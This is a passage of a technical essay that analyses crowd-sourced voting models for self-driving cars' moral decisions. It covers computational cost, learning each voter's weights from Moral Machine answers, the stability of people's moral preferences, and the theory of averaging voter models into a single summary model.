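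His analysis is stronger when applied to the stage before the vote. The voting system receives a short list of alternatives whose outcomes have already been predicted, so the oracle's work is done before it starts. If the car instead considered sequences drawn from ten possible actions, it might have 9,864,100 plans to compare. Computing every voter's fixed value for every plan would take about ten minutes, while the summary model would need half a millisecond. The summary model would then save the time described in the original argument. But the car would first have to predict the outcome of every plan, which would probably take much longer than either calculation.

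### A voting rule that is hard in theory

Some voting rules are NP-hard to compute. The best-known example is the Kemeny rule, which chooses the ranking with the smallest total disagreement with the voters' rankings. The disagreement between two rankings is the number of pairs of alternatives that they put in opposite orders.

In the earlier example, five people had to choose between swerving, the lorry and the wall. Three ranked swerving first, the lorry second and the wall last, and two ranked the lorry first, the wall second and swerving last. If the collective ranking matches that of the first group, each of the other two voters disagrees with it on two pairs, for a total of four disagreements. The best of the other five possible rankings, with the lorry first, swerving second and the wall last, has five. The Kemeny rule therefore selects swerving, whereas the Borda count selects the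 lorry. Swerving beats each of the other alternatives by three votes to two, and the Kemeny rule always selects an alternative that beats every other one by a majority.

The obvious method is to try all m! rankings. In 1989 Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved that the problem is NP-hard. *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (Peters, 2026) showed that it remains so with only three voters, settling a question that had been open for 25 years. The AI model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra found the proof, and Peters simplified it. Together with earlier results, it shows that the problem is NP-hard for any fixed number of voters from three upwards. With two voters it is easy, because copying either one's ranking gives the smallest possible total.

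Extra voters add little work because, as Peters explains, the rule depends only on the margin by which the majority prefers one alternative to the other in each pair. For ten alternatives that is 45 numbers, the same pairwise totals that the Borda count uses. Once the computer has them, it no longer needs the data from the 1.3 million voters. Trying all 3,628,800 rankings then takes about 160 million additions, or less than a fifth of a millisecond on the assumed chip. Running the voter models would still take most of the time.

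A better method avoids checking most of the rankings. For each set of alternatives, the computer finds the best way to order that set at the top of the ranking, building on the answers for sets with one alternative fewer. Ten alternatives have only 1,024 such sets. In *Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Computing Kemeny Scores*, Bredereck (2010) describes an algorithm for small numbers of alternatives whose running time is proportional to 2ᵐ·m²·n, for m alternatives and n votes. He tested his programs on Formula One seasons, winter sports results and search-engine rankings. The programs found exact solutions for real cases with up to 30 alternatives, and the number of votes hardly affected the running time.

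Thirty alternatives, however, would be too many for a car. They have about a billion subsets, and the formula gives roughly a trillion steps after the votes have been counted, which would take the assumed chip about a second. Each additional alternative would more than double that time. A designer who wanted to use the Kemeny rule in a car would have to keep the list short, but NP-hardness is no obstacle when the choice is between staying on course and a few ways of swerving.

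### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness rules out polynomial-time algorithms if P and NP are different, but it does not determine how slow the best algorithm must be. For that, theorists long relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow defines in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. 3-SAT is the problem of whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. According to the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, for some constant c greater than zero.

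The hypothesis is false. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm for 3-SAT whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. For every constant c > 0, that running time is therefore less than 2ᶜⁿ once n is large enough. A day later, Anthropic published *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), with an algorithm that one of its internal AI models had discovered. Both companies provided computer-checked proofs. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that there was also a simpler refutation by late November.

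Stenseke describes the running times of intractable problems as exponential or worse, which now needs correcting because 3-SAT has an algorithm that is faster than exponential, though no polynomial-time algorithm is known. His conclusions from NP-hardness still hold, since they assume that P and NP are different, which was still an open question in early December 2026. The Kemeny rule remains NP-hard for the same reason. The count of 2ⁿ − 1 plans is also unaffected, because when a combination of actions can have any value, a machine that skips one combination may miss the best.

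The refutation also does not help a car compute anything faster. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the version of OpenAI's algorithm with the best running time tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

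## Why nobody's preferences are fully known beforehand

By the earlier estimate, a car's chip could run 1.3 million linear voter models in about 2 milliseconds. But the computer has to learn each voter's model from about 14 answers, and the car may meet situations that none of those answers covered. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that the number of possible situations is infinite if a feature such as age can take any value instead of being sorted into a few categories. A voter model therefore has to extrapolate from a person's few answers to all the situations that person was never asked about.

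### How many answers a voter model needs

Nobody knows the true preferences of real respondents, so Noothigattu and colleagues tested their learning method on simulated voters, whose weights they did know. For each voter, they generated random pairs of alternatives and simulated a choice from each pair, including the noise of the Thurstone–Mosteller model. They then used the method to estimate the voter's weights from these choices. They ran the Borda count on new sets of alternatives, once with the true weights and once with the learned ones. The table shows how often the two winners matched.

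| Features | Voters | Alternatives | 30 comparisons per voter | 100 comparisons per voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 5 | 84.3% | 92.4% |
| 10 | 40 | 5 | 89.3% | 94.9% |
| 10 | 20 | 3 | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| 20 | 20 | 5 | 74.6% | 88.2% |

Random guessing would pick the right one of five alternatives 20 percent of the time. Doubling the number of features lowers accuracy because there are more weights to learn, but accuracy rises with twice as many voters, since errors in different voters' models partly cancel out.

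The Moral Machine data have 23 features and about 14 comparisons per person, so they are harder to learn from than any case in the table. Noothigattu and colleagues proposed asking each voter a few dozen questions, and they concede that 14 may be too few for truly accurate voter models. The simulated voters were also unusually easy to learn from, because they followed the linear formula exactly and, with the settings for ten features, noise would have reversed only about 6 percent of their choices.

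The system has 1.3 million voters instead of 20 or 40, so far more of the individual models' errors could cancel out. The collective choice could be quite accurate even if most of those models were poor. The researchers could not check this, because nobody knows which alternative would win under the respondents' true preferences.

### Why 14 answers cannot fix 23 weights

With so few answers, the calculation of a person's weights has no single solution. This follows from the formula of Noothigattu and colleagues, though they do not make the argument.

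Suppose the only features are the number of people killed and the number of dogs killed, and someone has answered one question, choosing to kill a dog rather than a person. Weights of −1 for a person and 0 for a dog fit that answer. So do weights of −3 and −2, which also put the two outcomes 1 apart. But if the choice is between killing one person and killing two dogs, killing the dogs scores higher under the first set of weights, and killing the person scores higher under the second. One answer is therefore not enough to determine which set is right.

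The same thing happens with 14 answers and 23 weights. Noothigattu and colleagues use maximum-likelihood estimation, which looks for the weights that make a person's actual answers most probable. For 14 answers, it maximises

L(β) = log Φ(β·d₁) + log Φ(β·d₂) + … + log Φ(β·d₁₄)

Here β is again the list of weights, and each d is the feature list of the chosen alternative minus that of the rejected one. Suppose the 14 differences are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Then some list of weights makes β·d equal to 1 for every answer, because there are more weights than answers. With these weights, each answer has a probability of Φ(1) ≈ 0.84. Doubling all the weights raises this to 0.98, and tripling them raises it to 0.999. Scaling the weights up further always improves the fit, so no finite list of weights fits best.

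Some weights would fit all 14 clicks perfectly even if the person had clicked at random, so a perfect fit does not show that the model has learned anything about the person.

The differences may not be independent, for instance if two dilemmas contrast the same characters. Contradictory answers to those two would stop some weights from growing forever. But with fewer answers than weights, the weights can always change without affecting the fit. If the 14 differences are independent, there are nine separate ways to do this. One of them changes no predictions, because the total number of characters is the sum of the 20 character counts, so raising the total's weight by 1 and lowering each of the 20 character weights by 1 cancel out. The other eight can change what the model predicts for new dilemmas.

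Tang and Ye (2019), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate*, state that models of this kind have a finite estimate only if every nonzero list of weights predicts at least one answer correctly and at least one incorrectly. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, describe an older result by Cover. If the answers were coin flips, a finite estimate would become likely only with about twice as many answers as weights, or about 44 answers for the 22 weights here. People whose answers follow the features closely would have to give more, because consistent answers are easier to fit perfectly. These results assume large samples and particular kinds of features, so 44 is only a rough guide.

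A model can still be useful when an estimate is missing. The simulation with 20 features and 30 comparisons also fell short of this threshold, yet it found the right winner 74.6 percent of the time. In practice, the software stops after a finite number of steps, and the weights reached by then may be roughly in the right proportions.

Designers can also restrain the estimate, for example by penalizing large weights, so that it has a single finite value. The penalty then determines whatever the person's answers do not. Noothigattu and colleagues mention no such restraint, and they do not explain what their software did when no finite estimate existed. If it stopped at some point, the size of a person's weights depended partly on when it stopped. That would affect the summary model, because larger weights have more influence on an average.

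### Learning from other people's answers

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to infer more from the same data. The model assumes that the weights of people in a group, such as a country, come from a common normal distribution. It estimates each person's weights together with the group's average weights, how much people differ, and which weights tend to go together. If people who care strongly about infants usually care about pregnant women too, the model can estimate someone's weight for pregnant women from their answers about infants.

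Kim and colleagues tested a model on Moral Machine respondents in groups of 4 to 128. The model learned from each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. Its accuracy rose steadily as the group grew. When they modelled each person separately, adding respondents did not change accuracy, because one person's answers had no effect on another's model.

But the model's guesses about a person lean towards their group's average. Suppose a group's average weight for some feature is 1, and one member's answers alone suggest −1. If the model treats both sources as equally reliable, it will estimate that member's weight at 0. More answers would bring the estimate closer to −1, but the Moral Machine has only about 14 per person on average. A vote among such models is therefore partly a vote among group averages, and it represents people with unusual views least accurately.

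Sharing information between people does not always work, either. *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (Wang, So and Korlakai Vinayak, 2024) studies a different model, in which people prefer whichever item is closer to their personal ideal and everyone measures closeness in the same unknown way. When each person answers far too few questions for the number of features, the individual ideals cannot be learned, and in general nothing can be learned about the shared measure of closeness, even from infinitely many people. The answers become informative about that measure if the items vary in only a few underlying ways. Kim and colleagues made a similar simplification when they replaced the character types with 18 more general features, so that a female doctor counts as both female and a doctor.

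### Whether people give the same answer twice

Some people change their answers when researchers repeat moral questions. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) reports a study in which 288 people judged whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five, in six stories, and answered again about a week later. On average, 14 percent of the answers moved from one side of the scale to the other.

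*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) used comparisons more like the Moral Machine's. Participants decided which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The larger of its two studies analysed 52 people. When nearly everyone agreed on the patient, people gave their usual answer at least 99 percent of the time. In three contested cases, they did so only 86 to 88 percent of the time.

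Answers were least stable when a person's own weights gave the two patients similar scores. The Thurstone–Mosteller model predicts this, because a little noise can reverse a close call. But close calls are also the most informative questions, since they show exactly where a person's preference switches. A website could ask fewer questions by choosing each one based on the person's earlier answers. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that how much this helps depends on how much people's answers vary and on what the designers assume about their preferences.

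More answers would average out random noise, but they would help less if the person's weights were changing. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate linear model on each session of about 60 answers. Two models of the same person agreed on 82.7 percent of all possible comparisons, while models trained on a perfectly consistent rule agreed on 89.3 percent. Boerstler and colleagues take the gap as evidence that people change how they decide, although random noise could also produce it. Models of different people agreed on 77.7 percent, surprisingly close to the same-person figure. But those models used all of each person's sessions, so the comparison probably makes people look more alike than they are.

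*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, offers better evidence of change. It analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions of kidney decisions. Participants changed their answers to repeated cases 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the case. Models of the same person agreed less when the sessions were further apart, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). For the least stable participants, models trained on one session generally made more errors over time.

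Some participants came to rely more heavily on the feature they cared about most. They may have been getting tired or working out what they really thought. Keswani and colleagues note that the choices alone cannot show which, so designers do not know whether to trust the earlier answers or the later ones. The sessions covered only two weeks, but a car might use a voter model for years.

Neither kidney study tested driving dilemmas, and Boerstler and colleagues warn that the results for those might be very different. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise from careless answers to cancel out across voters. This is reasonable for purely random mistakes, because if everyone has the same chance of answering wrongly, and that chance is below one half, mistakes shrink a majority but do not reverse it. But mistakes that push many people in the same direction do not cancel out, however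 many people vote.

### Whether realistic scenes change the answers

The way a survey presents a dilemma could cause such a shared mistake. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save five people from a runaway trolley is to push a man in front of it. In *Virtual Morality*, Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016) found that 10 percent of participants endorsed pushing him when they read the story, but 63.3 percent pushed him in virtual reality.

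Choices in traffic dilemmas seem less sensitive to presentation. *How does the method change what we measure?* (Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments in which 178 people, mostly students, chose which of two obstacles a car should spare. Some dilemmas appeared as text and others as realistic three-dimensional scenes. Participants saved children about 90 percent of the time and elderly people about 10 percent of the time, with only small differences between formats. The clearest difference was in one experiment, where participants valued elderly people more in the realistic scenes. These results offer some reassurance that a simple website can measure preferences about traffic.

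Sütfeld and colleagues found that participants who had about four seconds chose much as they did with unlimited time. With only 1.2 to 1.6 seconds, participants paid less attention to age and possibly to gender. The researchers could not tell whether these participants had misidentified people, pressed the wrong button or run out of time to think. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a review by Pucci and Gagliardi (2025), describes a case in which drivers had two seconds and poor visibility. Of those who had to choose between hitting one person and hitting five, only 43 percent saved the five.

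Even if a car could poll people during an emergency, their hurried answers might reflect their preferences less accurately than answers given at leisure. This is a reason to collect preferences in advance, however fast the car can compute.

### What the car can recognise in time

A voter model can use a weight only if the car can detect the corresponding feature. The car can determine whether a manoeuvre endangers its passengers or people outside. It can often count pedestrians, and with a map and a view of the traffic lights it might infer whether they are crossing legally. A child's height is a clue to age. But a doctor on the way home usually looks like anyone else, and pregnancy may not be visible. Even Sütfeld's participants sometimes needed longer to tell elderly people from other adults in the realistic scenes, where no label identified them.

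A car may also recognise things that the voter models have no weight for, such as a cyclist, which is not one of the Moral Machine's 20 character types. The 22 original features also don't record whether the car would have to swerve, although Sütfeld and colleagues found in one of their experiments that people somewhat preferred to let the car stay in its lane.

A linear model can handle some uncertainty about who is in the road. Suppose a voter's weight is −1 for the death of an adult and −2 for the death of a child, and the car estimates a 70 percent chance that a pedestrian is a child. The expected value of the pedestrian's death is 0.3 × (−1) + 0.7 × (−2) = −1.7. The car could also multiply each weight by the probability that the person would die.

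That calculation assumes that voters consider a one-in-five risk of death for each of five people as bad as the certain death of one, but the Moral Machine did not test whether they do. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that their alternatives also leave out degrees of harm, so the data cannot show how many broken legs a voter would accept to avoid a death. People do seem to care about risk. In one set of experiments that Pucci and Gagliardi review, participants became less willing to minimise total harm as the danger to the driver increased.

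Designers could drop every feature that the car cannot reliably recognise, which would also ease the shortage of answers. With only five features, such as the numbers of adults, children and animals, whether they are passengers, and whether they are crossing legally, each person would have given nearly three answers per weight. But six of the 13 dilemmas in a session contrast people by gender, fitness or social status. Without those features, the answers to these six could reveal little except preferences about passengers and legal crossing.

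## Averaging millions of voters into one model

Noothigattu and colleagues addressed the lack of time by averaging 1.3 million voter models offline into one summary model with 23 weights. By the earlier estimate, this saves about 2 milliseconds compared with running every voter model. But averaging also means the designers don't have to argue about which voting rule to use, because almost every familiar rule selects the same alternative when applied to the summary model.

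### From weights to values

In the Thurstone–Mosteller model, the value that a person with weights β gives to an alternative with features x is

U = β·x + noise

The noise is independent for each alternative, with mean 0 and variance ½. When someone compares two alternatives, the difference between their noise terms has variance 1, which gives the earlier formula Φ(β·(a − b)). The value needs no constant term, because adding the same constant to every alternative's value would not change their order.

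The software learns a person's weights by maximising a function, L(β). This function is concave, so the search cannot get stuck on a lower peak, which makes the calculation quick enough to repeat for each of 1.3 million people. As explained earlier, fourteen answers cannot determine 23 weights, so the following example assumes that the software has found everyone's weights.

Suppose there are only two features, the number of passengers killed and the number of pedestrians killed. The car can hit the wall and kill three passengers, scrape along the lorry and kill two, or swerve and kill one pedestrian. The feature lists are (3, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1). There are three voters, Ana, Ben and Carla.

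| | Weight per passenger | Weight per pedestrian | Value of wall | Value of lorry | Value of swerving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −0.7 | −0.4 | −2.1 | −1.4 | −0.4 |
| Ben | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Carla | −0.3 | −1.5 | −0.9 | −0.6 | −1.5 |
| Summary model | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.5 | −1.0 | −0.8 |

Ana's fixed value for the wall is 3 × (−0.7) + 0 × (−0.4) = −2.1, and the other values follow in the same way. Ana and Ben would swerve, while Carla, who cares most about pedestrians, would scrape along the lorry. The summary model averages the three voters' weights, which gives −0.5 for a passenger and −0.8 for a pedestrian. In an emergency, the car multiplies these weights by the features of each alternative, adds the products, and picks the alternative with the highest total. It swerves, because swerving scores −0.8, compared with −1.0 for the lorry and −1.5 for the wall.

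### Why the summary uses the mean

Ideally, the summary model would reproduce the voters' average preference profile, giving each possible ranking its average probability across all voters. But there is no simple formula for the probability of a ranking, so Noothigattu and colleagues saw no straightforward way to find the weights that would do this best. They tried to match the voters' values instead of their rankings.

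They measured the match by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, which is zero only when the two are identical. They proved that, for every alternative, the mean of the voters' weights minimises the divergence between the average of the voters' values and the summary model's value.

The proof is short. Let β̄ be the mean of the N voters' weights. For an alternative x, the average of the voters' noisy values is again normally distributed, with mean β̄·x and variance 1/(2N). A summary model with weights β gives a normal distribution with mean β·x and variance ½. Working out the divergence between them gives

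divergence = constant + (β̄·x − β·x)²

The constant does not depend on β, and the square has its minimum, zero, when β = β̄. In the example, changing the summary model's pedestrian weight from −0.8 to −1.0 would raise the divergence for swerving by 0.04. Because β̄ is the best choice for every x, the designers can compute it without knowing which alternatives the car will meet.

This result concerns values rather than rankings, so it does not show that the summary model picks the same winner as a full vote. The match is also not especially close. For 1.3 million voters, the formula gives a minimum divergence of about 6.5, because averaging so many people removes almost all the noise, while the summary model still has as much noise as a single person. The extra noise does no harm here because the car compares only the fixed values.

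A simpler reason to use the mean is that the summary model's value for an alternative is then the average of the voters' fixed values for it, so the alternative with the highest summary value also has the highest total value. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that if each person's welfare is a weighted sum of features, a system maximises total welfare by always choosing according to the average of people's weights.

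This argument assumes that one unit of value means the same for everyone. In the Thurstone–Mosteller model, the noise in a person's answers sets the unit. Someone who answers consistently therefore gets larger weights, and more influence on the average, than someone who cares just as much but answers less consistently.

### Swap dominance

Noothigattu and colleagues apply a voting rule to the summary model by treating the model as a whole population. If the model gives a ranking a probability of 10 percent, they count it as the ranking of 10 percent of the voters. The next table does this for the summary of Ana, Ben and Carla. The two rankings in each row are the same except that swerving and the lorry are swapped.

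| Swerving above the lorry | Share | Lorry above swerving | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve, lorry, wall | 33.2% | Lorry, swerve, wall | 25.4% |
| Swerve, wall, lorry | 17.2% | Lorry, wall, swerve | 10.6% |
| Wall, swerve, lorry | 7.5% | Wall, lorry, swerve | 6.1% |

In every row, the ranking that puts swerving above the lorry has the larger share. Noothigattu and colleagues call this relation swap dominance. Let π(σ) be the share of voters with the ranking σ, and let σᵃᵇ be the same ranking with a and b exchanged. Then a swap-dominates b if

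π(σ) ≥ π(σᵃᵇ) for every ranking σ that puts a above b

Swerving also swap-dominates the wall. For instance, 33.2 percent of this imaginary population rank swerving first, the lorry second and the wall last, but only 6.1 percent hold the reverse ranking.

The researchers' main theorem concerns voting rules with three properties. An anonymous rule treats all voters alike. A neutral rule treats all alternatives alike, so if every voter swaps two alternatives in their ranking, the result swaps them too. Under a monotonic rule, if a winner moves up in some rankings, it still wins and no losing alternative becomes a winner. Plurality and the Borda count have all three properties, as does the Copeland rule, which selects the alternative that beats the most others in head-to-head contests.

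According to the theorem, any such rule, applied to a single Thurstone–Mosteller model, selects the alternative with the highest fixed value, though others may tie with it. In the example, swerving gets 50.4 percent of first-place votes, against 36.0 for the lorry and 13.6 for the wall. It gets 1.34 Borda points per voter, against 1.11 and 0.55. In one-to-one contests, it beats the lorry with 57.9 percent of the votes and the wall with 75.8 percent. The car can find the winner without calculating any of these numbers, by comparing the fixed values −0.8, −1.0 and −1.5.

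### Why the theorem holds

The proof begins by showing that an alternative with a higher fixed value swap-dominates one with a lower fixed value. Suppose a has the fixed value μₐ, b has the lower fixed value μ_b, and their noisy values turn out to be two numbers u and v, with u greater than v. Either a received the higher number or b did. From the formula for the normal distribution, it is more likely that a did, by a factor of

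exp(2(u − v)(μₐ − μ_b))

The fixed values of swerving and the lorry differ by 0.2, so a gap of 1 between their noisy values makes this factor about 1.5. The other alternatives have the same values in both cases, so they don't affect it. Adding up all the ways a ranking can arise shows that each ranking with a above b is at least as probable as the same ranking with a and b swapped.

It remains to show that a voting rule with the three properties cannot select b and reject a if a swap-dominates b. Suppose it did, with swerving as a and the lorry as b. In the first row of the table, the left-hand ranking has a surplus of 7.8 percentage points over the right-hand one. Suppose the voters who make up this surplus first move the lorry up to just below swerving, and then move swerving down to the lorry's old position. The lorry has only risen, so by monotonicity it still wins, and swerving still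 loses because it has only fallen.

Once the surplus voters in every row have done this, the left and right columns have exactly traded shares, so the new profile is the original with the names "swerving" and "lorry" exchanged. A neutral rule must then exchange the results too, so swerving wins and the lorry loses, which contradicts the previous paragraph. A rule that selects the lorry must therefore also select swerving. The alternative with the highest value swap-dominates all the others, and every rule has to select something, so it always selects that alternative.

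### What the agreement between rules means

The theorem applies to the summary model's imaginary population, and the rules can still disagree on the rankings of real voters. In the five-person example at the beginning, plurality selected swerving and the Borda count selected the lorry. Neither alternative swap-dominates the other there, because three people rank swerving first and the lorry second, two rank the lorry first and swerving last, and nobody holds either ranking with the two alternatives exchanged. Designers who average the weights avoid choosing between the two rules only because the averaging has already determined which alternative wins.

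*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé, 2022) extends the theorem to more voting rules and more kinds of noise. Rahwan also worked on the original system. The paper replaces swap dominance with two weaker relations between alternatives a and b. One holds if at least as many voters prefer a to b as prefer b to a. The other holds if a appears among voters' top k choices at least as often as b does, for every k. The paper shows that the Kemeny rule and six others can select an alternative while rejecting one that a majority prefers to it. But when the voters' rankings come from a single model such as the summary, all seven rules select only alternatives that no other alternative beats.

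This removes the difficulty of computing the Kemeny rule for long lists, because the car can find the Kemeny winner among any number of alternatives by picking the one with the highest value in the summary model.

Fioravanti and colleagues argue that the agreement among these rules helps justify the car's decision for a designer, who can cite the good properties of many rules at once. This justification is weaker than it sounds, because Carla could accept that all the rules select swerving from the summary model and still object that nobody asked her before averaging her weights with Ana's.

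### Stability

As the car approaches an obstacle, some manoeuvres may become impossible and drop off its list of alternatives. Ideally, losing an alternative that the car was not going to choose would not change its choice, but with the Borda count it can.

Noothigattu and colleagues give an example with five alternatives. Half of the voters rank them x, u, v, y, w, and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. Counting one voter from each half, x gets six Borda points and y gets five, so x wins. If u and v drop out, the rankings become x, y, w and y, w, x. Now y gets three points and x gets two, so y wins. The winner under the Copeland rule also changes from x to y. A car that repeated such a vote could switch from one plan to another only because two other plans had become impossible.

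The researchers call a rule and a model *stable* if this cannot happen. Let f(A) be the winners from a set of alternatives A, and let B be a smaller set within A. If at least one winner from A is still available in B, stability requires that

f(B) = f(A) ∩ B

This means the winners from the smaller set are exactly the earlier winners that remain in it. If none remain, the definition requires nothing.

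They prove that the Borda count and the Copeland rule are both stable when the designers apply them to a Thurstone–Mosteller model such as the summary. An alternative's fixed value depends only on its own features, so removing the wall does not change the −0.8 for swerving or the −1.0 for the lorry. Both rules select exactly the alternatives with the highest value, so removing any of the others has no effect. If swerving became impossible, the car would scrape along the lorry.

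Plurality is harder to classify, but it is also stable with the summary model. In a Thurstone–Mosteller model, the factor in the proof is greater than 1 whenever the fixed values differ, so the better alternative always has strictly more first places. Stability can fail for a profile that has swap dominance but does not come from such a model. Noothigattu and colleagues construct one in which two alternatives tie at 45 percent of first places, and one of them wins by 55 percent to 45 when a third, losing alternative drops out.

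### How often the summary matches a full vote

None of these results guarantees that the summary model picks the alternative that would win a vote among the individual models. It does for Ana, Ben and Carla, whose expected Borda points add up to 3.79 for swerving, 3.35 for the lorry and 1.86 for the wall. Noothigattu and colleagues tested how often the two methods agree for larger groups.

The experiment used simulated voters. Each of ten features had an average weight chosen at random between −1 and 1, and each voter's weight for that feature came from a normal distribution around that average, with a variance of 1. The summary model used the mean of the voters' true weights, so errors in learning the weights could not affect the result. The experiment then compared the model's choice among five alternatives with the Borda winner of the full vote.

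The two matched more often as the number of voters increased, up to 93.9 percent of the time. In separate tests, agreement reached 96.2 percent with three alternatives instead of five, and 94.7 percent with 20 features instead of ten.

According to *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, the share of random pairs on which two voters agree depends on the angle between their lists of weights. By that formula, two typical voters in this simulation would agree on only about 58 percent of pairs. But the voters' differences were scattered evenly around a shared set of averages, and averaging handles that kind of disagreement best. A population divided into two opposed camps would be a harder test.

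The researchers then ran the comparison on the models they had learned from the Moral Machine data. They estimated the Borda winner of the full vote by sampling rankings. Over 3,000 test cases, the summary model selected the same winner 98.2 percent of the time with two alternatives. Agreement fell gradually as they added alternatives, to 95.1 percent with ten.

At these rates, the summary model differs from the full vote in about one case in 56 with two alternatives and one in 20 with ten. Some mismatches may come from the sampling, which can pick the wrong winner when a vote is very close, so the true agreement may be slightly higher. The results are good evidence that averaging the weights rarely changes the outcome of a vote among these particular models.

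### Agreement with the models and agreement with people

The figures measure how often the summary model agrees with the full vote, not how often the car would do what the 1.3 million people want. Both use the same learned weights, so an error in the weights affects both. If a programming mistake had reversed the sign of every weight, the models would have ranked more deaths above fewer. With two alternatives, the summary model and the full vote would both have reversed their choices, and they would still have agreed 98.2 percent of the time.

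Wojtowicz and colleagues later tested how well such models predict individual people. They randomly sampled 200 Moral Machine respondents who had answered unusually many questions, with about 69 comparisons each in the test. For each person, they fitted a linear model to four fifths of the answers and predicted the rest, repeating this until they had predicted every answer once. The models were right 60.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The same method was right 87.8 percent of the time for decisions about who should receive a kidney.

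The models were also overconfident. The researchers scored the predicted probabilities by log loss, which heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions. The average penalty was 1.005, whereas a model that always gave both options a 50 percent chance would score 0.693. Making the formula more complicated by adding the square of each feature lowered accuracy to 58.6 percent, and adding products of features lowered it to 58.1 percent.

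These results do not carry over directly to the voting system. Wojtowicz and colleagues used only the counts of the 20 character types, so their models could not account for whether the victims were passengers or whether they were crossing legally. The original models had both features but learned from about 14 answers per person instead of 69.

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a study of how people reason about kidney allocation, warns that aggregated preferences cannot represent a population if the individual models are inaccurate. This is right about errors that most of the models share, such as a missing feature, but too strong for purely random errors.

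### Changes to the method

Noothigattu and colleagues suggested that a few summary models might match the full vote more closely than one. Each could represent a group of people with similar weights. They left open how to form the groups and how to combine the models at runtime. The theorem about swap dominance would no longer apply, so the designers would have to choose a voting rule. The extra computation would probably be trivial for a car, since even a hundred summary models have only 2,300 weights in total.

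Published average weights could also reveal something about the voters whose data produced them. *Privacy-preserving Crowd-guided AI Decision-making in Ethical Dilemmas* (2019) adds differential privacy to the method. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that the result would be almost equally likely with or without any one person's data. Designers usually achieve it by adding random noise.

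Developers could instead skip the individual models and fit one list of weights to everyone's answers at once. Chatbot developers commonly do something similar when they train a system on people's choices between pairs of responses. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that the standard methods for this can violate Pareto optimality, the requirement that if every voter prefers a to b, the collective ranking must also put a above b. The fitting procedure penalises large errors more than small ones, so it may get a unanimous comparison wrong to reduce errors elsewhere.

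Learning each person's weights separately and then averaging them avoids this problem. If β·a is greater than β·b for every voter, it is also greater for the mean of their weights. However, the average can still override a majority. For developers who want to learn a single list of weights directly, *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers an algorithm that violates unanimous and majority preferences less often than the usual method.

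Designers could also give some people more weight in the average. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a rule that nobody's welfare, averaged over all of the system's decisions, may fall below a chosen floor. They prove that the best policy under this rule still maximises a weighted total of everyone's welfare, but gives more weight to people who would otherwise fall below the floor. They tested this on 2,387 people's preferences about chatbot responses. Using the ordinary average left some people worse off than random choices would have. A floor limited these losses, but raising it lowered the group's average welfare.

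## What a single summary of many people loses

On the Moral Machine data, the summary model picked the winner of the full vote in 95 to 98 percent of test cases. A vote with three people and two alternatives is enough to show how the model and the full vote can pick different winners.

### How averaging can reverse a vote

The Thurstone–Mosteller model calculates the probability that a voter prefers a to b from β·(a − b), which we can call the strength of the voter's preference for a over b. Suppose two voters prefer a with strength 1 and a third prefers b with strength 3, which counts as −3 for a.

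| | Strength for a | Probability of choosing a |
|---|---|---|
| First voter | 1 | 84.1% |
| Second voter | 1 | 84.1% |
| Third voter | −3 | 0.1% |
| Average | −0.33 | 56.1% |

The summary model averages the voters' weights, so its strength is (1 + 1 − 3)/3 = −1/3, and it picks b. The full vote averages the voters' probabilities of choosing a, which gives 56.1 percent, so a wins.

The results differ because Φ flattens out. Tripling a preference's strength from 1 to 3 only raises the probability from 84.1 to 99.9 percent, and nobody can contribute more than one vote. Averaging the weights counts all the extra strength, so one voter with a strength of 30 would outweigh 29 opposing voters with a strength of 1 each, even though the 29 would win the full vote with 81 percent.

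### Caring more or answering more consistently

Strength is, in effect, how much a person cares divided by how inconsistent their answers are. If it measured only how much people care, b would be a reasonable choice, because the third voter would lose more from a than the other two together would lose from b.

Suppose all three voters care equally, so that each values their preferred alternative 3 units more than the other. If the noise is 3 units for the first two voters and 1 unit for the third, their strengths are again 1, 1 and 3. The summary model then overrules the first two voters, who care just as much as the third, only because they answered less consistently. No one can tell from their choices alone whether they were tired, found the question difficult or cared less.

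Designers could scale every voter's list of weights to the same magnitude before averaging. More consistent voters would then have no extra influence, but the average would also lose any real differences in how much people care.

### Whether averaging lets a majority dictate

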